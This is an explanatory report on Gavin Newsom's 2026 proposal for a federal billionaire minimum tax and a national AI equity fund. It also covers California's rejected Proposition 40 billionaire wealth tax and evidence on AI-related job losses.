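# Gavin Newsom's 2026 proposal for a federal billionaire tax and a public equity fund for AI

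## What Newsom proposed in June 2026

On 26 June 2026 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, called for a national minimum tax on the very rich and a national fund that would own a large part of the AI economy on behalf of all Americans. His Substack essay, *It's time for a national billionaires’ tax and a new social compact*, also proposed several more familiar measures: new inheritance rules, higher corporate taxes, and an end to the loans that let wealthy shareholders live off their stock without selling it.

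The proposal is a platform idea with no draft bill. A governor cannot introduce legislation in Congress, and Ballotpedia's *Gavin Newsom* lists the end of Newsom's term as 4 January 2027. His aides told CNN that the agenda was part of his deliberations about running for president in 2028, as Dovere reported in *Gavin Newsom opposes a California wealth tax*.

### The two days in June

The timing of Newsom's proposal came from a dispute over a state tax in California. A health care union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, had collected signatures for Proposition 40, a ballot measure that would impose a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of the state's billionaires. Newsom opposed it and spent June trying to get the union to withdraw it before the 25 June deadline. A week before the deadline, the union offered to drop the measure if he would back a 2% tax in the state legislature. His spokesperson,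 Tara Gallegos, replied that the smaller tax had the same fundamental flaws (Fortune, 2026).

The talks ended without a deal late on the Thursday, and the essay went online on Friday morning. Newsom's first sentence is about the night before, when it "became certain" that Californians would vote on the tax, and his second announces that he will vote no. (They rejected it in November, a defeat that Garden-Monheit and Linden (2026) discuss in *California Billionaires Got a Tax Break for Fighting the Wealth Tax*.)

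Newsom had been advocating a federal wealth tax for at least eleven days before he set out the position in his essay. ThinkAdvisor's *Gavin Newsom Rushes to Sink California Billionaire Tax Before June Deadline* (2026) reported on 15 June that he had started doing so. He was also trying to stop the state tax during those days, so the earlier date does little to separate the two efforts.

### The minimum tax

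Newsom describes the tax as "a modern Buffett Rule". The original Buffett Rule, named after the investor Warren Buffett, was an Obama-era principle that the very rich should not pay a lower tax rate than ordinary workers. In Newsom's version, the wealthiest people would pay "at least the tax rate their own workers pay".

Income is what a person receives over a year, such as wages, dividends or the profit on a sale. Wealth, or net worth, is the value of everything the person owns minus what they owe. Someone who bought a share for $10 and still holds it when it is worth $50 has an unrealized gain of $40. The US generally does not tax that gain as income until the owner realizes it by selling the share. A person's wealth can therefore grow by a billion dollars in a year while they report very little income.

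A minimum tax puts a floor under the share of income that a person pays in total. If the ordinary tax bill comes to less than the floor, the person pays the difference. A wealth tax is a charge on net worth itself, and the owner owes it even in a year without any income. How much a minimum tax collects depends almost entirely on what counts as income. Take a founder who holds $10 billion in shares, draws a salary of $1 million, pays $350,000 of tax on it and sells nothing all year. Here is what three different taxes would add to that bill, at rates picked only for the arithmetic:

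| Type of tax | Extra tax if the shares rise to $11 billion | Extra tax if the shares fall to $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 25% minimum on taxable income | None | None |
| 25% minimum on taxable income plus unrealized gains | About $250 million | None |
| 2% tax on net worth at year's end | $220 million | $180 million |

Newsom's wording fits either of the first two rows. He refers to a minimum tax and to tax rates, which makes the third less likely, but he does not say whether unrealized gains would count. Clanton and Carson reported for Bloomberg on the day of the proposal, in *Newsom Floats Federal Wealth Tax After California Deal Fails*, that he had not specified a rate or exactly what the government would tax.

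The proposal gives no number for the floor either, and "the tax rate their own workers pay" could mean several different rates. A single worker earning $60,000 pays roughly 8% of it in federal income tax in 2026, or roughly 16% including the employee's share of payroll tax (the levy for Social Security and Medicare). An engineer at the same company may pay twice that. James Joyner's response to the essay, *Taxing Billionaires* in Outside the Beltway, also notes that payroll tax is the largest tax many Americans pay, and that the Social Security part stops at about $185,000 of earnings. The choice of rate matters because the top federal rate on gains from long-held shares is already 23.8% when the owner sells. A floor of 16% on taxable income would add little, if anything, to the tax bill of a billionaire who sells stock, and it would take nearly nothing from one who doesn't. To do what Newsom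 wants, the tax probably has to count unrealized gains in some form.

Bloomberg's headline called the plan a federal wealth tax. Cooper (2026) also wrote, in the Associated Press story *Newsom calls for a national billionaires’ tax*, that Newsom had embraced a wealth tax. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who has proposed his own wealth tax, told reporters the same Friday that Newsom's plan was not one. The text of the essay better supports Khanna's view of the label, but he then described the plan as a tax on loans, which is only one part of it.

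In his essay, Newsom describes those who would pay the tax as "billionaires" and "the people at the very top". AP, CNN and Bloomberg all reported a lower threshold, a net worth above $100 million. CNN and Bloomberg attributed that figure to the Substack post, but the essay does not contain it. The three newsrooms are unlikely to have arrived at the same number independently, so it may well have come from Newsom's staff, but none of their stories names a person who supplied it.

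CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, changed the meaning again in July by writing of anyone "making" more than $100 million, which is a test of income. A person with $100 million in stock that pays a 2% dividend makes $2 million a year from it, so they would meet a $100 million threshold for net worth but fall far short of one for income. A CalMatters newsletter later mixed the two by describing a "wealth tax" on people who make that much. A net worth threshold would not turn the plan into a wealth tax, because Congress could use net worth to decide who is subject to the rule and still tax only their income.

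### Loans, inheritance and corporate tax

Newsom's second tax item is the "tax-free lifestyle loan", his name for borrowing against stock. Fortune (2026) had described the practice in January as part of a strategy nicknamed "buy, borrow, die". Suppose the founder has shares that cost $1 million and are now worth $21 million. Selling them would produce a $20 million gain and a federal tax bill of nearly $4.8 million at the top rate. The founder can instead keep the shares, borrow against them from a bank, and pay interest on the loan. The founder owes no income tax on the borrowed cash because it has to be repaid and the law does not treat it as income.

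The last step comes when the owner dies. For tax purposes, a rule called step-up in basis treats the heirs as if they had bought the asset at its value that day, here $21 million. They can sell at once, repay the bank and owe no income tax on the $20 million of growth. Estate tax may still apply.

Newsom objects to both the borrowing and the passing on of assets "with the gains untaxed", and concludes that "we should close it", but he does not say how. Reports the following week supplied at least three methods, none of which is in the essay. Cooper wrote that Newsom wanted to make it illegal for the wealthy to borrow against their portfolios in this way. The CBS News headline, *Gavin Newsom wants to ban the "buy, borrow, die" tax strategy*, also suggested a ban, though the story opened with a call to eliminate a loophole. Khanna took the plan to be a tax on the loans. In the Sacramento Bee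 report *California Governor Calls for National Tax on Billionaires After Opposing State’s Version*, Russell (2026) wrote that Newsom would tax capital gains at rates similar to or higher than those on regular income.

A ban on loans against stock would raise money only if the owners then sold shares. A tax on the loans would bring in revenue while the borrower is alive, but lawmakers would have to separate a billionaire's credit line from ordinary debt. Joyner at Outside the Beltway thought taxing loans would be absurd, given that the government subsidizes home mortgages through the interest deduction. Higher capital gains rates would not affect unrealized gains and might make borrowing more attractive. A fourth option, repealing the step-up, would leave the loans legal and collect the tax at death. It would address Newsom's complaint about untaxed inheritance fairly directly, and he could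 include it in his next item.

That item is a promise to "rewrite our inheritance rules". Newsom's reason is that about $124 trillion will pass between generations over the next twenty years, and the share passing among the ultra-wealthy could "lock in a permanent American aristocracy of inherited wealth". He does not say how large that share is, and the total includes the houses and retirement savings of people who are not ultra-wealthy. Russell and CalMatters both reasonably took the promise to mean higher taxes on inheritances. But Newsom names no tax rate and no size of estate at which new rules would apply, and he doesn't mention trusts, the legal arrangements through which many rich families hold and pass on property.

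Corporate tax is the only tax item in the essay from which a reader can work out a rate. Newsom wants a return to "pre-2017 corporate tax rates" but gives no figure. The tax act that President Trump signed in 2017 replaced a top federal rate of 35% with a flat 21%. Going back would raise a large company's tax bill on $100 million of taxable profit from $21 million to $35 million.

He would also close offshore loopholes through which multinationals "shift profits on paper". In a typical arrangement, an American company assigns a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pays the subsidiary to use it. The payment lowers the company's reported profit in the United States and raises the subsidiary's profit abroad, even though the factories and engineers have not moved. Newsom does not say which of the many rules on such payments he would change.

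### The public equity fund

Newsom also proposes "a national public equity fund that takes a major stake in the new economy", so that every American will "own a piece of the future" that AI builds. He writes that automation could create enormous growth, and that the question is who benefits.

Equity is ownership of part of a company, held as shares. If a company has issued 1,000 shares and the fund holds 100, the fund owns a tenth of the company. It receives a tenth of any dividends, and its holding rises and falls with the value of the company. If the shares carry votes, it also has a tenth of the votes. Some shares carry none, so a government could in principle share in the profits without having a say in the business. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. The best-known example is Norway's, which invests the country's oil revenue. Newsom's public equity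 fund would presumably be a sovereign wealth fund, though he avoids the term.

Newsom's language about every American owning a piece also brings his proposal close to universal basic capital, the idea of giving everyone a share of income-producing assets. A basic income, by contrast, is a regular cash payment that leaves the ownership of companies unchanged. The two can feel alike to recipients, since a fund might pay dividends by check. But a shareholder's income grows if the companies do well, and that seems to be the point of Newsom's proposal. It is unclear whether he means personal accounts, a yearly dividend or simply public ownership through the Treasury. Joyner asked how individuals would get a stake at all, and he thought the one use Newsom describes in any detail was ordinary job retraining under a new name.

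Newsom writes that "part of this fund" could pay for a transition for people who lose their work. His examples are a laid-off factory worker in Ohio and a young coder in San Francisco with a thousand unanswered applications. He says the help could include severance pay, benefits that follow a worker from one job to the next, and "enhanced employment insurance".

Later in the essay, Newsom discusses the federal tax, corporate and inheritance codes together. He presents universal child care, free higher education and career training, health care and an industrial policy for AI as programs the country could pay for if it acted on the agenda. Cooper likewise tied the spending to revenue from the proposals as a whole, but an aide told CNN that the fund itself would cover the whole list, from worker benefits to health care.

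The aide's version would require far more of the fund than anything Newsom wrote. If taxes pay for child care and college, the fund can start small, keep its shares and reinvest what they earn. If the fund has to pay, it needs a large income from the beginning. Young technology companies often pay no dividends, so the managers might have to sell shares to raise the cash, and every sale would reduce the stake that Americans own.

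He also left out most of the details needed to set up the fund. He gave no percentage for "major" and did not define "the new economy". Cooper took the phrase to mean AI companies, but it could also cover chipmakers, data center owners, or any firm that profits from automation. Newsom did not explain how the government would get the shares. Joyner could think of two ways, pressuring companies to give up shares or buying them on the stock market, but did not know which one Newsom had in mind. Newsom also did not say who would run the fund, who would choose its managers, or whether they would vote its shares. Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026), one of the few reports to treat the fund as the main story, adds little to what is in the essay.

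### Since the essay

Dovere said it was extremely early in the campaign cycle for any policy proposal, which may excuse some of the vagueness. Newsom seems to have seen the essay as a beginning. He closed by promising to write more "in the weeks ahead", starting with the loans, the inheritance code and "a future for everyone in the AI century".

Those essays do not appear to have been published. Newsom kept to the theme in speeches. In July he told an audience of Latino policymakers in Los Angeles that the old bargain, in which a working-class job could support a family, was dead and that AI would "finish it off". That month, CalMatters still described him as backing the fund without getting into details. Critics writing in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, pointed out that Senator Bernie Sanders and Khanna already had a bill for a federal billionaire tax, which Newsom had not endorsed.

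His main step on AI in the autumn was an executive order. He issued it while Washington was at a stalemate, Curi (2026) reported in September in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*. Such an order can direct California's agencies, but it cannot change federal tax law or acquire shares for the nation. At the start of December, he said that he might welcome technology executives who had supported Trump back to the Democrats, and might give AI leaders a role in shaping their industry's rules, according to Common Dreams' *‘Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!’* (2026).

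## Newsom's case for acting at the federal level

In his essay, Newsom argues that billionaires should pay more tax but that Californians should vote down a state tax on them. He reasons that a state cannot fix a national problem and that this tax was badly designed. He also makes a separate argument about AI, which supports the fund more than the federal tax.

### Why Washington and not Sacramento

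Newsom begins with political power. He writes that 10% of Americans own two-thirds of the country's wealth, and he describes a loop: "Money buys influence, and influence rewrites the rules." The new rules send more wealth to the same people, who can then buy more influence. His main example is the tax code, whose loopholes he says lobbyists wrote and politicians protected. On this view, taxing the very rich would raise revenue and also slow the growth of fortunes large enough to influence politics.

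Supporters of Proposition 40 could agree with all of that. Newsom differs from them in claiming that states cannot tax wealth that moves. When a billionaire leaves California for Texas or Florida, which have no personal income tax, California loses their annual income tax as well as any new levy. Newsom was already making this point in January, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Gavin Newsom literally started his career with funding from a billionaire*. California relies heavily on volatile income taxes from the rich, and Newsom warned that losing those taxpayers would hurt schools and health care.

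A federal tax is much harder to escape than a state tax because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, including abroad. Very wealthy people who renounce their citizenship can owe tax on their unrealized gains when they do so. How much this advantage matters depends on how many billionaires would leave California to avoid a state tax, which is disputed.

Newsom also objects to how Proposition 40 would have spent the money. It reserved almost all of its revenue for health care, and he points out that housing, child care and the public universities, among other things, would have received nothing. He thinks elected legislators should weigh such needs against each other in a budget, and that "a single advocacy organization" should not write the tax code on its own terms. The state's largest teachers' union had a similar complaint. Its own measure on the same ballot, Proposition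 3, would have made higher income tax rates on the top 2% of earners permanent and put the money into the general fund. About 40% of that fund pays for schools, according to CalMatters.

The complaint about earmarking is reasonable against Proposition 40, but it does little to support a federal tax, because a state tax passed by the legislature and paid into the general fund would also resolve it. In June the union offered to settle for a 2% tax passed by the legislature, and Newsom's office turned that down too. CalMatters also reports that he had quashed Democratic lawmakers' attempts to raise new revenue over the previous three years. Unless the 2% version kept the earmark, his worry about billionaires leaving probably mattered more than his objection to earmarking.

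### Why the public should own part of AI

Suppose a company pays an office worker $70,000 a year and then finds software that does the job for $10,000. The $60,000 it saves can go to its shareholders or to its customers as lower prices. The software developer may capture some of it by charging more. The worker gets none of it, except as a customer or a shareholder.

Newsom expects most of the gain from AI to go to owners, and he said in May that the richest 10% hold 93% of the value of the stock market. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, most of that income will go to people who are already rich, which will strengthen the loop between wealth and influence. A tax can recover some of the money afterwards, while a public stake would give everyone a claim on the profits from the start.

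Newsom had made most of this argument five weeks before the essay, when he spoke on 19 May at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. He predicted there that anger about AI and billionaires would dominate the next two election cycles, as Russell reported in *Newsom says AI resentment to dominate future elections. 'The pitchforks are here'*. In Rev's transcript, *CAP Ideas Conference*, he dismisses universal basic income: "We don't need charity. We need ownership." He called his alternative universal basic capital, and said that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were making the same point. He was also thinking about "public equity funds and dividends".

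Some of what he said that day is more specific than anything in the essay. He complained that employers pay payroll tax when they hire someone but can claim tax credits for automation, so the tax system favors replacing people. He doubted that unemployment insurance, which dates from 1935, would be adequate for clerical workers, and he pointed to Denmark, which by his account replaces 90% of lost wages over two years and then scales the payments down. He also named a program that California could build on, its 5.5 million savings accounts for children, which hold up to $1,500 each. He saw these as part of a framework for universal basic capital. Together, the accounts would hold at most about $8 billion.

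Newsom called the tax code broken and criticized the step-up in basis, but he did not propose a national billionaires' tax. He therefore raised public ownership in his speeches before he raised the tax.

### The May executive order

Two days after the speech, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-6-26*, which told state agencies to prepare for AI's effects on work. The governor's office announced it in *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), a press release that promised to explore "severance standards" and "universal basic capital concepts". Neither phrase is in the order itself. Its main deadlines were these:

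| Due date | What the agencies owed | Public result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | A review of research on AI and jobs | None apparent |
| 19 August | A dashboard of AI's effects on employment | Launched in June |
| 15 October | Reviews of collective bargaining and job training; options for steering AI toward the public good | None apparent |
| 17 November | Advice on layoff notices; a review of severance and equity for displaced workers; a plan to widen employment insurance | None apparent |

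The order requires agencies to report to the governor but does not require them to publish their reports, so he may have received some that the public has not seen.

In the order, equity mostly means workers' stakes in particular companies rather than a public fund. The November review was to cover severance and "other forms of compensation such as stock" for people who lose their jobs. Another item, which has no deadline, calls for the state's business office to support employee-owned companies. Both measures would help people with a tie to a particular employer, but a worker laid off by a failing company would gain little from its shares.

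The October item on the public good comes closest to the fund. It lets officials consider voluntary or mandatory programs that would direct part of AI companies' revenue to useful AI projects the market would neglect. Under these programs, the state would own no shares and residents would receive no dividends.

On 30 September Newsom signed a related bill, SB 951, which changes California's WARN Act, the law requiring larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs. From July 2027 they will also have to disclose when AI caused the cuts. The bill does not change the 60-day notice period, the penalties or the size of employer covered, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It will produce better information, but it gives laid-off workers no severance.

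The order also told agencies to use the results of a statewide public consultation on AI. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting the strain on resources, and setting rules for safe use. Public ownership is not among them. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents AI recommendations that the governor's office released on 18 November, a day after the last deadline, but they came from a different order and concern safety testing and emergency shutdowns.

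### What the figures on jobs can show

National figures show little sign so far of the displacement that Newsom fears. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but one weak month can have many causes.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. U.S. employers normally lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, keeps a similar count from employers' announcements. Its total since 2023 had reached 214,218 by the end of November, the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

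The trend looks more worrying than the total. Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Meanwhile, total announced cuts fell by 41%, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). But the monthly numbers vary widely. November's 20,992 AI-related cuts were more than sixteen times October's, and a few large companies can cause a swing of that size.

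These counts also depend on what employers announce and how they explain it. A company might blame AI because investors would rather hear about automation than weak sales, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash. Giella reports that New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, and that no employer cited AI in the following year. Either AI was causing very few of those layoffs or employers were not admitting it. An announcement is only a plan, which a company may carry out over several years or drop.

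The counts leave out people who were never laid off, such as the young coder in Newsom's essay who is looking for a job. They also do not subtract the jobs that AI creates.

The dashboard from Newsom's order does not rely on employers' explanations. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) scored the AI exposure of the occupation each person reported when claiming unemployment benefits. One score reflects whether language models could at least halve the time the occupation's tasks take, and another reflects how often people use Anthropic's Claude for those tasks. They then compared claims from occupations in the most exposed quarter of scores, such as software developers and customer service staff, with claims from the rest.

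Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims through May 2026. On the first score, the most exposed occupations produced 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, an increase that was not statistically significant. But claims rose and stayed high among college graduates in exposed occupations, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and the technology sector. Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic explains some of this. The researchers say that increases lasting into 2025 and 2026 are harder to explain without AI, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

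Later data have not changed the statewide result. Claims from the most exposed occupations averaged about 49,800 a month in the three months to October, slightly fewer than a month earlier, according to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). The tracker leaves out the self-employed and recent graduates who have not earned enough to qualify for benefits.

Newsom's claim is mostly about the future. In May he cited a forecast by Amodei that AI would hit half of entry-level white-collar jobs within about four and a half years, and asked his audience to consider what would happen "if he's wrong by half". Figures for 2026 cannot settle whether the forecast is right, because they reflect tools that companies have already adopted. The forecast depends on systems that don't exist yet, how quickly companies reorganize around them, and how much new work appears.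 Low unemployment today therefore does not refute it, and the 142,393 announced job cuts add only a little support. Someone who takes the forecast seriously could still support a fund now as insurance.

The argument for the fund does not require mass unemployment. Even if everyone kept a job, ownership would matter more than before if wages fell behind profits. Counts of layoffs and benefit claims would not show that change. Labor's share of national income would be a better measure, but Newsom does not discuss it.

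### The dispute over his motives

Critics suspect that Newsom proposed the national plan so he could oppose the state tax without appearing to side with billionaires. Rob Stutzman, a Republican strategist in Sacramento, came close to saying this in July when he told CalMatters that Newsom had "never banged this drum" and risked looking inauthentic. A Republican National Committee spokesperson accused Newsom of trying to "have it both ways" with progressives and establishment Democrats. Bloomberg's Erika D. Smith had used the same phrase about his AI policy a month before the essay, in *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI* (2026).

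His record gives them some support. He boasts that he has not raised taxes in eight years as governor, although critics dispute this. He also has long ties to rich backers. Lichtenberg reports that the oil heir Gordon Getty invested in most of Newsom's early businesses, and that members of the Getty family later gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to his campaigns. Newsom has no power to enact a federal tax, so proposing one costs those donors nothing for now.

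The best reply is that Newsom had made the same distinction between state and federal action months earlier. In January, he called the state tax "bad economics" but said he was open to a national conversation about taxing wealth, according to Lichtenberg. This is good evidence that he did not invent the distinction in June, but weaker evidence that he wanted a federal tax, because being open to a conversation committed him to very little. The fund is harder to dismiss as a last-minute invention, given what he had said in May.

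Kevin Liao, a Democratic strategist who worked on the billionaire Tom Steyer's "tax the rich" campaign for governor in 2026, gave CalMatters a less hostile explanation. He saw Newsom as balancing voters angry about inequality against the Silicon Valley donors who have funded much of his career. That seems the most plausible reading, and if it is right, Newsom could still believe his argument about mobile wealth and also find it convenient.

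Labor leaders worried instead that sharing the gains from AI would become a substitute for protecting jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, told CalMatters in July that she was pleased to see Newsom take on inequality, but it was "not enough to say, 'I feel your pain.'" She was warmer by the end of September, when he signed SB 951 and three other workplace bills. In the governor's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), she credited him with showing the country how to begin putting guardrails on AI at work.

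## The case for taxing wealth itself, and California's vote on it

Bernie Sanders, Ro Khanna and the union behind Proposition 40 think that the government should tax the fortunes of the very rich directly, and that a state can do this without waiting for Congress. In November 2026, Californians voted on whether their state should do so.

### Why tax wealth rather than income

Khanna dismissed Newsom's plan as a distraction on the day it appeared. Dovere quotes him as saying it would "raise a fraction of the revenue of an actual wealth tax". Khanna said "tech oligarchs" had themselves proposed the tax on loans, and he is probably right about its revenue, since it would reach only the money billionaires borrow. But a minimum tax that counted unrealized gains could raise far more.

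David Sirota, editor of the news site The Lever, objected more broadly that Newsom wants to tax income when billionaires make their money in other ways (Common Dreams, *'Thinking He Can Fool Everyone,' Newsom Backs One Billionaires Tax*, 2026). The Buffett Rule of 2012 had this weakness. It would have made millionaires pay at least 30% of their adjusted gross income (roughly the income on a tax return before most deductions), but a founder who sells no shares may have almost no such income.

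The favorite example is Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page. Gabriel Zucman, a French economist who championed Proposition 40, said in a statement relayed by Common Dreams that the two reported no taxable income in 2019, 2020 and 2023. But the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group in Sacramento, explains that the researchers used public securities filings, which show only that Brin and Page sold no stock in Google's parent company, Alphabet, in those years and took no pay or dividends from it. Income from other sources would not appear in those filings. The center also points to recent research suggesting that most very wealthy households have substantial taxable income, enough to cover their spending. So the billionaire who lives entirely on loans is not typical, though a household can report a large income and still pay no tax on most of the growth in its fortune.

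Supporters also compare tax rates. The findings in Proposition 40, printed in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, include an estimate by Emmanuel Saez, Zucman and two other economists that billionaires pay 24% of their income in tax and the average taxpayer pays 30%. Saez helped write the measure. The estimate counts more than the income people report on their returns. But because the gap is in tax as a share of income, a minimum tax on that same broad income would close it as directly as a wealth tax would.

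The better argument for taxing wealth is that it gives owners less control over when they are taxed. Billionaires can choose when to sell, and sometimes where they are living when they do, so they largely decide when an income tax applies to them. With a wealth tax, the law sets the date. A wealth tax also applies to fortunes that have already grown, which a tax on future gains would mostly leave alone. That matters to anyone who shares Newsom's worry about money buying influence. Sanders made a similar point when he endorsed the state tax in December 2025, saying "Our nation will not thrive when so few own so much," according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

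Supporters add that ordinary people already pay taxes on what they own. A California homeowner pays about 1% of the home's assessed value every year, even after losing a job, and a car owner pays an annual fee of 0.65% of the car's value. Someone who owns a billion dollars in stock pays no state tax for holding it.

### From federal bills to a state tax

Members of Congress have introduced several wealth tax bills, but none has passed. The bill Khanna and Sanders introduced in March 2026 would charge billionaires 5% of their net worth every year. The 2021 and 2024 versions of Massachusetts Senator Elizabeth Warren's Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act would charge 2% a year on net worth between $50 million and $1 billion, and 3% on anything above that. A household with $2 billion would owe $49 million a year under Warren's rates.

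SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West did not want to wait for such a bill because the cuts it hoped to offset had already begun. The 2025 federal budget law reduced funding for Medi-Cal, California's health insurance program for low-income residents, which covers nearly 15 million people. According to the findings in Proposition 40, the state could lose up to $19 billion a year. The union expected its tax to raise about $100 billion, enough to cover roughly five years of those losses.

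California was also an obvious place to try a wealth tax. It has between 200 and 250 billionaires, who together hold more than $2 trillion, and its citizens can pass a tax themselves by collecting enough signatures to put it on the ballot and winning a majority of the vote.

The union's plan would have used a one-time tax to cover a continuing loss. The California Budget & Policy Center, though sympathetic, warned that the state would face the same choice again within several years unless Washington restored the money. The revenue was also uncertain. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), a nonpartisan analysis for voters, predicted "tens of billions of dollars", followed by a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax. Other economists expected the state to lose money overall, mainly because they thought more billionaires would leave.

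### How Proposition 40 would have worked

The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and had a net worth of at least $1 billion. Spouses counted as one person, so a couple with $600 million each would have met the threshold. The rate was 5% of the entire net worth, including the first billion.

To avoid a sudden $50 million bill at the threshold, the drafters phased the rate in. It dropped by 0.1 percentage points for every $2 million by which a fortune fell short of $1.1 billion:

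| Taxable net worth | Rate | One-time tax |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0% | None |
| $1.05 billion | 2.5% | $26.25 million |
| $1.1 billion | 5% | $55 million |
| $2 billion | 5% | $100 million |
| $200 billion (roughly Mark Zuckerberg's fortune) | 5% | $10 billion |

The phase-in was steep. Between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, each extra dollar of wealth would have added 55 cents of tax on average.

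The measure used one date to decide who owed the tax and another to value their wealth. A billionaire who left California in February 2026 would still have owed the tax, while one who arrived in March would not have. But the state would have measured the fortune on 31 December 2026, so a fall in share prices during the year would have lowered the bill. The residence date was set early so that, by the time of the vote, leaving would no longer avoid the tax. A court might have found it unlawful to tax people based on where they lived before the measure passed, so the drafters included a fallback to the earliest residence date the law would allow.

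Each person's taxable wealth excluded houses and land they held directly, pensions and most retirement accounts. Art, jewelry and vehicles that spent at least 270 days of 2026 outside California were generally exempt, as was up to $5 million of miscellaneous assets. Genuine debts reduced the total, but loans from relatives did not.

Listed shares are easy to value because they have a market price. The measure would have valued a private company at its book value (assets minus debts in its accounts) plus 7.5 times its average annual profit. A company with a book value of $200 million and average profits of $40 million would have been valued at $500 million, and a 40% stake in it at $200 million. This formula would badly undervalue a fast-growing startup that makes losses. The drafters therefore set a minimum at the value investors had put on the company in any funding round within two years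 of the valuation date, unless the owner had strong evidence that it was too high.

Founders worried more about a rule on voting rights. Many keep shares with extra votes so they can run a company after selling most of it. Under Proposition 40, the state would have presumed that a founder's share of a private company was at least as large as their share of the votes. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a private company worth $20 billion but casts 40% of the votes. The stake is worth $2 billion and should be taxed $100 million. Under the presumption, it would have been valued at $8 billion and taxed $400 million. The founder could have submitted an appraisal to correct the value, but would have needed "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding legal standard.

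#### A $2 billion fortune

Suppose instead that a founder has $2 billion in listed shares and $200 million in houses. The houses would not have counted, so she would have owed $100 million on the shares. She could have paid it all in 2027 with her income tax, or paid $20 million a year for five years, with an annual charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance after the first payment. If the state calculated that charge before each installment, it would have come to $6 million, $4.5 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, bringing her total to $115 million.

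Someone whose wealth was almost all in a private company might have struggled to raise the cash to pay the tax. Taxpayers whose bill exceeded the value of all their publicly traded assets could have signed a deferral contract with the state. They would then have paid 5% of whatever they later took out of the assets the contract covered, even after leaving California, and their estates would have paid the rest when they died.

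#### Where the money would have gone

The state would have put 90% of the revenue, after administrative costs, into an account for health care and 10% into one for education and food assistance. Lawmakers could have spent up to $25 billion a year from the two accounts but could not have used the money to replace existing state funding.

The tax revenue would also have bypassed the rule that reserves part of the state's general revenue for schools, which helps explain why the California Teachers Association opposed a tax that set aside some money for education. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, opponents put the cost to schools at more than $3 billion a year. That estimate compares the school funding with what an ordinary tax of the same size would have provided, so it does not mean that schools' existing budgets would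 have fallen by $3 billion.

### The campaign and the result

Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. Their main committee, Building a Better California, took in more than $333 million, including over $100 million from Brin alone (Associated Press, *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires*, ABC News, 2026). The committee also paid for rival ballot measures. According to *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026), these helped drain the union's budget before the main campaign began, because the union spent most of its available money gathering signatures earlier in the year.

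Opposition extended well beyond the campaign's donors. Planned Parenthood's California affiliates, the California Medical Association, firefighters and building trades unions urged a no vote, as did both candidates for governor. Many opponents wanted more money for health care but feared the state would lose steady income tax revenue in exchange for a temporary windfall. Sanders held rallies for the tax across the state, and the California Nurses Association supported it.

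Much of the advertising warned ordinary Californians that their retirement savings would be taxed next. This claim had a small basis in the measure, which would have taxed billionaires' Roth accounts, a type of retirement account with tax-free withdrawals, on balances above $10 million. Opponents also noted that two-thirds of the legislature could amend the measure without another public vote. But any amendment had to further the measure's purposes, and the constitutional clause authorized only a one-time tax on billionaires. The legislature could already propose taxes on financial assets without Proposition 40.

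An October poll by UC Berkeley found 45% of registered voters in favor, 43% against and 12% undecided, Newsweek reported. The Associated Press called the defeat on 9 November, six days after the election. That evening's count was 52.9% no and 47.1% yes. Support was two points higher than in the poll and opposition ten points higher, so most undecided voters seem to have turned against the tax. This shift fits both the union's complaint that billionaires bought the result and a common pattern in which doubtful voters choose the status quo, and these figures don't show which explanation is right.

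A majority of voters under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten of those 65 and older opposed it, according to the AP Voter Poll. About half of voters from households earning less than $100,000 voted yes, so the tax lacked clear support even among people with no prospect of paying it.

CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported that the union plans to return in 2028. The campaign said this depends on whether patients' health care is protected in the meantime.

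### Propositions 41 and 42

The billionaires' committee also put Propositions 41 and 42 on the ballot in case the tax passed. Both contained wording that conflicted with Proposition 40. If conflicting measures pass in California, the one with more yes votes generally prevails.

Proposition 40 would have reached a majority in the 9 November count if about 315,000 people had switched from no to yes. Even then, a court could have struck down the tax, because Proposition 40 would have had nearly 5.5 million yes votes and Proposition 42 had 5.6 million.

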